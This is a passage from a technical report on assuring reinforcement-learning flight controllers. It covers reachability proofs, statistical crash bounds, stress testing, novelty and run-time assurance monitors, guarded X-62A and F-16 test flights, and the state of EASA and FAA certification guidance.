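| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Reachable states calculated in 14.6 s, but the requirement does not hold |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Inconclusive |

The attitude controller, a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, kept the body out of a specified unsafe region. For the aeroplane, the verifier calculated the reachable states, but the controller does not always keep the aircraft within its limits. Neither the verifier nor the other five tools in the comparison solved the quadrotor benchmark. This does not mean that the quadrotor's controller is unsafe, because the verifier's bounds on the reachable states may have been too loose.

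This is progress, because *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) described formal verifiers as slow and restricted to small ReLU networks, whereas the attitude controller uses smooth sigmoid units.

The proofs still cover only a few seconds of flight, often from a small set of starting states. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) analysed 1.2 seconds of flight for a simulated quadrotor that started within a box of 2 by 10 by 5 centimetres, with its starting velocity almost fixed. One older method that divided the starting states evenly had not finished after 27 hours. A short proof can cover a longer flight if every state reached at the end lies within the original starting set, because the same proof then applies again.

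Akinwande and colleagues do not say that their benchmark controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, but their method works the same way however a network was trained. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, report advances in training and verification, but several of the reachability methods they tried did not produce the guarantees they wanted. When a proof fails, engineers may be able to repair the controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proposes using the reachable states to work out what the network must do differently.

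### Why a proven controller can still crash

A proof applies to the equations of motion that the verifier used. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with steps of 0.1 seconds and assumed that the rate of change stays constant during each step. This can underestimate how fast an unstable motion grows. For example, a deviation that grows as e²ᵗ becomes 403 times as large in three seconds, but only 237 times as large in the stepped model. A proof for the stepped model could therefore miss a violation in continuous flight. Smaller steps reduce this error but require more calculations.

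Physics missing from the model is probably a greater danger. In the wind-tunnel tests by Wada and colleagues, the effective delay was more than ten times the communication delay. A stability proof based on the communication delay alone could have been mathematically correct for a controller that still oscillated in the tunnel.

Engineers can add an error term to the model and prove safety for every error up to a chosen limit. This term is zero in the attitude benchmark, so the benchmark's proof does not allow for gusts or an inaccurate model. Engineers could choose a realistic limit by comparing the model's predictions with recorded flights, one step at a time. However, the largest error in those flights may be smaller than the error in a condition nobody has flown. A larger limit covers more error but makes the reachable sets grow faster, so the proof is more likely to be inconclusive.

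### Counting flights without a crash

Statistical testing treats the policy as a black box and flies it many times in randomly chosen conditions. Suppose each flight has the same probability p of a crash, and one flight's result does not affect another's. The probability of n flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n for large n.

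The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the true crash probability were above the bound, the chance of n flights without a crash would have been less than 5%.

In the drone-racing study described earlier, two of the policies trained for the 3-inch drone each flew 1,000 simulated flights without a crash. The bound for each is 3/1,000, or 0.3% per flight. That sounds low, but a flight lasted only 12 seconds, so the total was 3.33 hours. The bound per hour is

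3 / 3.33 ≈ 0.9 crashes.

A policy that crashed on average once every two hours would have had about a 19% chance of passing the same test. The bound for real flights is weaker still, because the researchers flew each policy only three times on a given drone. Even if all three flights ended safely, the crash probability could be as high as 63%. (The approximation 3/n does not work for so few flights, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

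Aviation usually limits catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Demonstrating this rate by counting failures alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. A thousand computers like the one that trained the Skywalker policy would need about 62 years to simulate that much flight. A single crash would raise the required total to 4.7 billion hours.

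Converting 12-second flights into an hourly rate also assumes that a crash is equally likely at any time. Short flights cannot reveal a failure that takes ten minutes to develop, such as one caused by a drained battery.

### Only the conditions sampled

The bound applies to the mixture of conditions that the simulator produced. If 1% of 1,000 flights take place in strong wind, only ten test the policy there. Even if none of the ten crashes, the upper bound on the crash probability in strong wind is 26%. An operator on a windy coast would need a different bound from one in a sheltered valley for the same policy.

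Conditions missing from the simulator are a bigger problem. If they make up a fraction w of real flights, the overall crash probability is

p = (1 − w)pₛ + wpₘ,

where pₛ is the crash probability in the sampled conditions and pₘ is the probability in the missing ones. Suppose 1% of real flights meet icing and the simulator has no model of ice. The 1,000 successful flights limit pₛ to 0.3%, but pₘ could be anything up to 100%, so the overall bound is about 1.3%. More simulated flights without ice could never bring that bound below 1%.

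Durand and colleagues recommend deliberately testing rare conditions that the simulator can reproduce, then weighting the results by how often each condition is expected to occur in service.

### Searching for rare crashes

Random sampling wastes most of its flights on ordinary weather. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second learned agent chooses the gusts, sensor errors or other disturbances during each flight, while the flight policy stays fixed. This agent gains reward for causing a crash and loses reward for using improbable disturbances, so it searches for the most likely way to crash. The training adversary described earlier could use any disturbance within its bounds without penalty.

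Suppose gust strengths follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. The aircraft might crash after one gust of four standard deviations followed by two calm moments, or after three gusts of two standard deviations each. The three moderate gusts are about seven times as likely, so the agent would favour them. The search gives engineers a specific sequence of events to study, but not a crash rate. If it finds no crash, the policy may be safe, or the agent may have searched poorly.

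Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate. Engineers make dangerous conditions more common in simulation, then weight each crash by the probability of its conditions in service divided by their probability in the simulation. In a constructed example, an aircraft crashes whenever one gust exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million flights. Measuring that rate to within about 10% would take roughly 98 million ordinary simulated flights. If engineers instead centre the simulated gusts on 4.75 standard deviations, about half the flights crash, and about 540 flights give the same accuracy.

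The saving will seldom be this large for real aircraft, because engineers do not know in advance exactly which conditions cause crashes. If the policy also fails in a rare combination of light wind and long delay, a test that concentrates on strong gusts may miss those failures and give far too low an estimate. The estimate also depends on the assumed weather. If real gusts were 10% stronger than assumed, the crash in this example would be nearly eight times as likely.

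Durand and colleagues fit a fast statistical model to the simulation results so far, use it to choose further simulations, and then estimate the failure probability with importance sampling. They demonstrate the method on a system that locates a runway from camera images, so its value for flight control remains to be shown. They also describe a NASA tool, SysAI, that needs fewer simulations than random sampling but requires engineers to specify the general shape of the boundary between success and failure.

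When a search finds a crash, engineers will probably want to retrain the policy. They can keep the crash as a test case for later versions, but the retrained network is a new controller that may fail elsewhere, so its count of flights without a crash starts again at zero.

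## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and handing over control

Simulated flights, however many, cannot test a controller in conditions that the simulator left out, so engineers also want protection during flight. Two kinds of software can provide some. A novelty monitor checks whether the measurements, or the aircraft's responses to commands, resemble those in training. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft can still recover from its current state.

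Unfamiliar conditions and the need for help do not always coincide. *RAPTOR*'s drone flew well with mismatched propellers, which were outside its training conditions. A novelty monitor would have been right to raise an alarm, even though the drone needed no help. An aircraft descending at 50 m/s only 80 metres above the ground may need help at once, even if training included that speed and height many times.

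### Four measures of novelty

The simplest check compares each measurement with its range in the training record. It takes almost no computing, but it misses unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, such as the heavy aircraft in a strong wind described earlier. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) asks whether a new combination of familiar features should count as unfamiliar even if the network handles it well, and proposes withholding some combinations from training and testing on them afterwards. Testers of a flight controller could do the same, recording both the monitor's alarms and the policy's failures.

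Range checks also miss changes in the aircraft itself. A monitor can detect these with a dynamics model, which predicts the next measurements from the current ones and the latest command. Suppose the model predicts that an elevator movement will change the pitch rate by 1 degree per second, and the measured change is 0.3. Both values are within the normal range, but the difference suggests that the elevator has lost much of its effect. This method can reveal delays, weak motors and faults, but only after the aircraft has responded. The monitor also has little to compare when a control surface hardly moves, a limitation the Citation's online learning shared in steady flight.

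Setting the alarm threshold is difficult because the monitor makes so many comparisons. If normal prediction errors follow a bell curve and the monitor checks them 100 times a second, a threshold of three standard deviations produces about 970 false alarms an hour. Requiring three large errors in a row reduces this to about one every 140 hours and delays detection by only 0.02 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a gust lasting half a second affects 50 successive checks, so the real false-alarm rate would be much higher.

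Ensemble disagreement compares the predictions of several dynamics models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The predictions tend to agree where the data were plentiful and diverge elsewhere. Unlike prediction error, disagreement can be computed before the command reaches the actuators. But if the elevator weakens while every input looks normal, the models will all predict the response of a healthy elevator, so they will still agree. They also share any mistakes in the simulator that produced their training data.

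An ensemble of policies would probably make a worse monitor. An aircraft in a given state has one correct next state for each command, apart from noise, but there may be several good ways to fly it. The simulated walking robots described earlier each learned their own posture, so their policies would normally have disagreed even when each could walk well.

### The spread of predicted returns

A critic can also supply a measure of novelty if it estimates the whole range of possible returns. RUN-DSAC, mentioned earlier as part of a hybrid controller, trains such a critic. Homola, Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, used it to train policies for a simulated Citation II. The critic estimates quantiles of the return, such as the value that 10% of outcomes fall below. The software calculates the average return Q and standard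 deviation σ from these quantiles, and training then favours actions with a high value of

Q + μσ.

The policy favours predictable actions when μ is negative and uncertain ones when it is positive. Homola and colleagues trained a "Conservative" version starting at μ = −1 and a "Risky" version starting at μ = 1. In both, μ moved steadily to zero over the first 125 training episodes. The spread therefore affected training, but the finished policy does not use it to choose commands.

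Training included target pitch angles of up to 20°. In one test, the target rose to 40° about 40 seconds into the flight, bringing the aircraft close to a stall. The critics' average predicted return fell and the spread of predicted returns widened, as an alarm for unfamiliar conditions would require. The comparison below includes DSAC, which estimates this spread but does not use it in training.

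| Training method | Tracking error in training conditions | Spread near the stall | Oscillation near the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative RUN-DSAC | 3.95% | Smallest | Intermediate |
| DSAC | 5.95% | Intermediate | Most |
| Risky RUN-DSAC | 9.36% | Largest | Least |

The Risky policies had the widest spread but oscillated least, and they followed the 40° target better than the DSAC policies. A wide spread therefore did not mean that a policy was about to fail, and a threshold chosen for one policy might be useless for another. Homola and colleagues found that the Risky policies had covered a wider range of angles of attack in training, which may explain their steadier flight.

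The Conservative policies had the lowest average tracking error in all five unfamiliar conditions and under all seven faults. They also oscillated more than the Risky ones when a fault changed the aircraft's response, and the researchers suspect that the Conservative policies had adapted too closely to the training conditions. A small spread could be misleading for such a policy, because the critic's estimate of the spread in an unfamiliar state is an extrapolation and may not be large.

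### Missed and false alarms

Homola and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold, so they report no rates of missed or false alarms. No other flight-control study described here tested any of these four measures as an alarm in unfamiliar flight and counted both missed and false alarms. Valentin notes that simple novelty scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap substantially. When scores overlap, lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

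Testers could measure this trade-off by adding a monitor to the condition sweeps described earlier. They would let the policy keep flying after each alarm and record the outcome. A missed alarm would be a loss of control with no warning or a warning too late for recovery. A false alarm would be a warning on a flight that the policy completed safely.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous conditions are rare. Suppose 1 flight in 1,000 meets a condition that the policy cannot handle, and the detector identifies 95% of these flights but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 flights, it would detect 95 of the 100 dangerous flights and raise 999 false alarms, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false.

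A novelty alarm is better suited to mild responses, such as slowing down, climbing or alerting a pilot, than to deploying a parachute every time. The decision to take control away from the policy can depend on whether the aircraft is running out of room to recover.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance places a trusted monitor between the policy and the actuators, an arrangement that some aviation standards recognise. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, describe several versions. A basic one works as follows:

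1. The untrusted policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts whether the aircraft could still recover if it carried out that command.
3. If it could, the monitor passes the command to the actuators unchanged.
4. If not, a simpler recovery controller takes over.
5. The policy regains control when the aircraft meets set conditions. In some designs, the recovery controller stays in charge until the flight ends.

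The monitor only has to assess the policy's current command, so engineers can concentrate their verification on the monitor and the recovery controller, which are usually much simpler than the policy.

The switching boundary separates the states in which the policy may continue from those in which the recovery controller has to act. It has to lie well inside the safety limit, because an aircraft that has not yet broken the limit may already be unable to avoid doing so. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft exactly at the minimum safe distance from another but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

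### How much height a recovery needs

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 m/s when its policy fails. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the problem and switch, and the recovery controller then slows the descent at a steady 20 m/s². If v is the descent rate, t the delay and a the upward deceleration, the aircraft needs a height of

vt + v²/2a = 50 × 0.5 + 50²/(2 × 20) = 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 metres.

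The monitor therefore has to start responding at 87.5 metres or higher. At a descent rate of 25 m/s, the same formula gives about 28 metres, so the boundary has to change with speed.

The calculation also depends on the aircraft model. To slow the descent at 20 m/s², the wings must produce lift of about three times the aircraft's weight, because they also have to counter gravity. Suppose ice reduces that lift by 30%, the reduction in maximum lift that Dally and van Kampen used in their icing test. Gravity is unchanged, so the deceleration falls by about 45%, to 11.1 m/s².

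| Difference from the model | Height needed |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5 m |
| The aircraft falls freely during the 0.5-second delay | 102 m |
| Detection and switching take 1 second | 112.5 m |
| Ice reduces lift by 30% | 138 m |
| Ice reduces lift by 30%, and the delay is 1 second | 163 m |

If the wings were iced and the monitor still used the original boundary, the aircraft would hit the ground at about 33 m/s, even though the monitor and recovery controller had both worked as designed. A boundary of 163 metres would cover every case in the table but would also interrupt many descents that the policy could have completed safely.

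### Changing a command gradually

A monitor can also change the policy's commands slightly before a full recovery becomes necessary. Hobbs and colleagues call this filtering. The filter chooses the command u closest to the policy's command u_policy while keeping the aircraft recoverable:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here h is the safety margin, and α is a function that rises with h and is zero when h is zero. The aircraft may use up its margin quickly when there is plenty left, but only slowly near the boundary. At the boundary, the margin must not shrink.

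In the altitude example, ignoring the delay, the margin is the altitude minus the height needed to stop the descent, or h = z − v²/40. If α(h) equals h per second, the constraint becomes

u ≥ 20(1 − h/v),

where u is now the upward acceleration. At a descent rate of 50 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Altitude | Margin h | Minimum upward acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 112.5 m | 50 m | 0 m/s² |
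| 87.5 m | 25 m | 10 m/s² |
| 62.5 m | 0 m | 20 m/s² |

At 87.5 metres, the filter would raise a commanded acceleration of 5 m/s² to 10 m/s², but leave a command of 12 m/s² unchanged. This is smoother than an abrupt switch, but it still relies on the assumed maximum deceleration, so ice would again make the calculated margin too large.

### A hazard analysis of a guarded network

A policy, monitor, recovery controller and pilot may interact unsafely even if all the calculations are correct. Hobbs and colleagues examined these interactions for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In it, a neural network trained with PPO would fly an uncrewed wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside its permitted airspace. A modified F-16 (the X-62A) or a modified Learjet would stand in for the uncrewed wingman, with a safety pilot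 aboard.

Their method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for accidents that can happen even when no component breaks. For each command in the system, analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the pull-up in the altitude example, they are:

- The recovery controller pulls up when it should not, perhaps into another aircraft.
- It does not pull up when it should.
- It pulls up too early or too late.
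- It stops before the descent has ended, or continues until the aircraft stalls.

Analysts then work out how each unsafe command could arise and write requirements to prevent it. Two protective functions might conflict, for example, if the wingman could avoid a collision only by leaving its permitted airspace. The designers would need to decide beforehand which function takes priority.

The planned test had several layers of protection. As a backup to the filter, the test aircraft's own safety system could switch off both the network and the filter and restore the aircraft's normal handling. The pilot could also take over at any time. The aircraft would fly only in daylight and good visibility, within set altitudes, while the lead aircraft followed a planned manoeuvre. Testers could begin with a simulated lead aircraft before using a real one.

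The analysis produces safety requirements, not a failure rate, and the study did not include the planned flight test. Hobbs and colleagues also describe Have Raider, an earlier test programme with a conventional formation controller. Its automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, while the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. Testing a new monitor this way would let engineers count unnecessary interventions before giving it control.

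### Learning when to switch

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a monitor to choose when to switch from an autopilot to a recovery controller, instead of calculating the switching boundary. They treated the autopilot of their simulated hexarotor, a drone with six rotors, as a black box. The recovery controller cut the thrust and opened a parachute, after which the autopilot could not take over again.

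At every step, the monitor chose between continuing and deploying the parachute. The penalty was 1 point for leaving the permitted flying area, a chosen amount α for deploying the parachute, and zero for safe flight. If the monitor had only one chance to decide, it should deploy the parachute whenever the probability of leaving the area exceeded α, which is 10% for α = 0.1. In a real flight the monitor can also wait, so the best decision depends on whether a later deployment would still work.

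Lazarus and colleagues' monitor calculated a weighted sum of the drone's velocity, the direction and distance to the nearest edge of the area, the wind, and whether the parachute was already open. They did not use a deep neural network because it would have been hard to verify. With a weighted sum, engineers can inspect each weight and check, for example, that heading towards a nearby edge makes deploying the parachute more favourable.

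Training needed special care because random exploration would often end flights early. Deploying the parachute at random in 0.1% of steps would end about 63% of 1,000-step flights, so the monitor would rarely learn what happened when a flight continued.

Lazarus and colleagues report that the learned monitor consistently outperformed one designed by hand. This supports learning the boundary between safe and dangerous conditions when it depends on several variables at once. However, the monitor learned this boundary from a simulator. If real gusts carried the drone further than simulated ones, the monitor could deploy the parachute too late. A learned monitor therefore needs its own tests in unfamiliar conditions.

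### Guarded flights on the X-62A and VENOM F-16s

The X-62A can imitate other aircraft and run experimental control software. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its simulation system confines experiments to a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's, leaving the safety pilot some room to recover. Automatic safety trips disconnect the experimental controller if the aircraft crosses set limits.

That extra room matters because a pilot may react more slowly than software. If a pilot took 2 seconds to respond in the altitude example, the aircraft would need 162.5 metres instead of 87.5 to recover.

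Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, a Vietnamese news report, says that agents completed 12 flights in December 2022 that included simulated air combat, and stayed within the airspace boundaries. In 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within about 600 metres of it during a series of 21 flights. A test pilot could switch the automatic system off at any time. Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024) reports that the aircraft later carried US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet.

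In April 2026, agents used real data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A into position to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* adds that a safety pilot was aboard to take manual control if necessary.

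A parallel programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules meant to keep the aircraft within user-set limits. The Air Force announcement, republished by EIN Presswire as *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), gives neither the limits nor how often the rules intervened.

The VENOM programme extends such tests to modified F-16s from the ordinary fleet. Pilots began flight checks of the aircraft in June 2026, and an agent controlled one in flight in July, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). The US defence research agency DARPA (2026) says that a pilot can use a switch to change between human and agent control, and that the modification does not change the jet's core software. The pilot is the only safeguard identified in either account, as neither describes automatic limits on the agent's commands.

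These flights show that test teams can let agents control fighters while keeping a human ready to intervene. The announcements do not report how many pilot takeovers or automatic disconnections occurred, so they do not provide a failure rate for the agents or their safeguards. Lockheed Martin and DARPA also do not describe the agents in the 2026 flights as trained with reinforcement learning, so those flights may provide little evidence about policies trained that way.

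### When the backup fails too

The main objection to run-time assurance is that the condition that makes the policy fail may also make the backup fail. Ice can make the policy's commands wrong and also reduce the lift available for a recovery. A faulty airspeed sensor can give false readings to the policy, monitor and recovery controller at the same time. Separate software does not help much if all of it depends on the same damaged elevator.

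A constructed example shows how much this matters. Suppose the policy loses control once in 1,000 flights and the backup fails in 1% of recoveries. If the failures are independent, the aircraft crashes once in 100,000 flights. Now suppose a tenth of the policy's failures happen in ice, where the backup fails half the time. The overall crash rate is then

0.001 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000059,

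or nearly six crashes in 100,000 flights. Testing the backup only in ordinary weather would miss most of this risk.

Lazarus and colleagues argue that a recovery controller is generally easier to design than the main controller because it need not complete the mission. A parachute can also serve as the backup, even when a drone's motors have failed. But a drone descending under a parachute at 5 m/s from 100 metres would drift 200 metres in a 10 m/s wind, perhaps out of its permitted area. The monitor would need to allow for that drift when deciding when to deploy the parachute.

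Designers can also make the backup rely less on parts the policy uses, for example by giving the monitor its own airspeed sensor. Hobbs and colleagues call for run-time assurance to be completely independent of the primary controller. Software and some sensors can realistically be independent, but both controllers still share the same airframe, the same surrounding air and usually the same control surfaces.

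A third response is to set the safety margin for an aircraft that performs worse than the model predicts, but this causes more unnecessary interventions. A novelty monitor could reduce their number by enlarging the margin only when the aircraft seems to be behaving abnormally. For example, if prediction errors suggested that the wings were producing less lift than expected, the safety monitor could raise the switching height from 87.5 to 138 metres. This would work only if the novelty monitor detected the ice before the aircraft needed the extra height.

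These measures reduce the risk of a shared failure but cannot rule it out. The backup therefore needs testing in the conditions where the policy fails, starting from the states in which the policy loses control. A recovery controller that works well from level flight may fail if it takes over when the aircraft is nearly upside down.

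## Building the case for certification

Even with good test results, a monitor and a backup, a policy can't control a passenger flight until an aviation authority accepts the evidence for it. The main authorities here are EASA in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both designed their software approval methods for programs that people write line by line.

### How civil aircraft software gets approved

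Approval starts with the consequences of failure. Engineers list the ways each function could fail, including giving a wrong output without warning, and rate the worst effect of each failure. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be. It also determines the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test the software. These are the usual values for large aeroplanes:

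| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | DAL | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft, with multiple deaths | Below 10⁻⁹ | A | Every branch, and each condition that can change a decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 10⁻⁷ | B | Every branch |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Below 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
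| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Below 10⁻³ | D | No set amount |
| None | No target | E | None |

An inner loop that an airliner needs to stay controllable would normally be level A.

Engineers can add up the failure rates of valves, sensors and wires because those parts wear out at rates they can measure. Software doesn't wear out, and if it is wrong for a particular input, it is wrong every time. DO-178C, the software standard that both authorities accept, therefore uses assurance levels in place of failure rates. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly would take billions of flight hours, so for level A software the authorities accept disciplined development instead.

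Much of that discipline is traceability. For example, an autopilot might be required never to command a bank of more than 45°. Developers turn this into a detailed requirement that any requested bank above 45° be replaced with 45°. A programmer writes the code, and testers request 44°, 45°, 46°, 90° and an invalid value. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, Sherifi (2024) explains that every requirement leads to code and every line of code leads back to a requirement. If a line never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

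### Where a learned policy breaks the chain

Developers can still write the 45° requirement for a learned policy and test it, but the links between the requirement and the test are missing because no particular weight implements the limit. Ribeiro, an aerospace engineer at Delft University of Technology, notes that the combination of weights determines the action, which is hard for people to grasp. Engineers can trace and test the code that multiplies inputs by weights in the usual way, but this doesn't show that the policy is safe, because the same code would also run a dangerous one.

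Code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, also stops being useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. In ordinary software, coverage helps find functions that nobody asked for. A controller's firm but wrong command in an unfamiliar state is much like such a function, but coverage cannot reveal it.

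It may be tempting to treat the reward as the missing requirement, since it describes what the designer wants. But a requirement sets a limit that every flight must respect, whereas a reward allows one fault to make up for another. The Skywalker reward described earlier shows how. Suppose the target airspeed is 20 m/s and the aircraft must never fly slower than 12 m/s. One policy holds the target perfectly for 19 seconds, then spends one second at 10 m/s. Another flies at a harmless 19.5 m/s for all 20 seconds. The airspeed penalties, ignoring discounting, are:

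- 100 steps × 0.3 = 30 for the policy that breaks the limit
- 2,000 steps × 0.02 = 40 for the policy that respects it

If everything else is equal, the first policy gets the higher reward. A penalty for breaking the limit would help, but the policy would still be trained to maximise an average. Even with a penalty of 1,000 points, breaking the limit in one episode out of 1,000 lowers the average by only one point per episode.

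A simulator cannot serve as the requirement either, because it describes how the aircraft responds, not what the controller must achieve. The description may also be wrong. For example, the training simulator in the wind-tunnel experiments left out friction in the shaft. If the requirement had been only to fly well in that simulator, a controller that settled far from its target in the tunnel could still have passed.

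The simulator is better treated as test equipment whose accuracy needs its own evidence. Sherifi lists the simulator's accuracy as a separate claim, alongside the claims that the policy meets its requirements in both training and use, and that the policy's return on the real aircraft stays within a set margin of its return in training.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI systems by how much people remain involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the DAL, which reflects how serious the consequences of a failure would be. An inner-loop policy on a delivery drone seems closest to Level 3, while one on a piloted aircraft might count as Level 2 if the pilot could override it.

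EASA's main guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2 from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. It is not binding in itself, but EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which bind the applicant and cover features that the ordinary rules do not. The UK CAA has a special condition, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, that cites EASA's first concept paper alongside DO-178C.

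Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only offline supervised learning, and will not accept learned components at DAL A or B. An inner-loop reinforcement learning policy for an airliner meets neither condition. Offline learning ends before the system enters service, so the first condition also excludes a controller like the Citation's.

Binding rules are further away. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal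 will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan bases this rulemaking on Concept Paper Issue 2, which did not fully address reinforcement learning.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. It is a non-binding consultation draft, and was open for comment until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two ideas that would matter for a learned controller. A precise operational design domain would partly replace traceability, so developers would show that the system was working within declared conditions instead of linking each output to a rule. A system that made flying safer overall could also qualify for a DAL one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

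### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has started with individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, is a strategy and creates no new rules. Applicants are to use existing safety requirements except where these prove inadequate, and to begin with lower-risk uses. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first approvals will be for fixed models.

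By that definition, the Citation's online controller is learning AI, and most of the policies in the earlier sections are learned AI. *RAPTOR*'s policy is harder to classify because the FAA's distinction depends on whether the designer controls the algorithm or it adapts in operation, and both descriptions fit to some extent. The policy's weights never change, but its memory lets it adapt its commands to the vehicle.

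In meetings with industry, the FAA has also named characteristics it expects applicants to measure, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list them. Some suit a flight policy well, such as sensitivity, the change in output for a small change in input, which is much the same as the local gain discussed earlier. Precision fits badly because it compares the model's output with the expected output in the data. A network that recognises runways can learn from pictures with the runway already marked, but no equivalent labels exist for the correct elevator command at each instant.

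*RAPTOR*'s student did have an expected output, because it learned to copy its teachers' commands. A developer might therefore present a distilled policy as supervised learning. That classification would be arguable, but someone would still have to show that the teachers' commands were right, because the teachers learned through reinforcement learning.

The authorities hope to share one technical standard. A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE is writing it under two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. According to the two bodies' slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to DAL C, on both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The committee has left reinforcement learning for the second issue.

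The first issue of the standard is late. The slides gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the issue as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target of 30 June 2027, so a standard that covers reinforcement-learning policies will probably come after that.

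The FAA is also concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a model instead of on evaluating the finished one. This matters more for reinforcement learning because a well-run training process can still produce a bad policy. Most of Dally and van Kampen's training runs failed to produce acceptable policies, and records showing that the process was well run would not have distinguished those runs from the successful ones.

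ASTM International's practice F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, covers run-time assurance. It is voluntary unless an authority accepts it or requires it for a project. It applies to functions that are too complex to assure by the usual methods, however they were developed, so it does not in principle exclude reinforcement learning. Because the monitor checks only behaviour, the same arrangement could also limit a controller that keeps learning, but a developer would need to show that no learned change could defeat the monitor.

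| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Uses covered | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance, binding only through special conditions | Levels 1 and 2, at first up to DAL C | Not fully addressed |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Levels 1 and 2 | To follow |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Adds Level 3 | Included |
| FAA roadmap | Published strategy | Lower-risk uses first | A fixed policy would count as learned AI |
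| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft standard | Up to DAL C | Left to second issue |
| ASTM F3269 | Published voluntary practice | Functions that a monitor can bound | Not excluded |

Many questions about approval therefore remain open. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence.

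### A worked case: a delivery drone over farmland

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building such arguments to reinforcement learning, with the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding. The argument is harder to make for a drone, because it cannot stop safely in mid-air when something goes wrong, as a car often can on the ground.

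The example here is the hypothetical delivery drone from the earlier table. A learned policy with fixed weights sets the drone's four motor speeds. A conventional guidance system plans the path, and the drone has a parachute.

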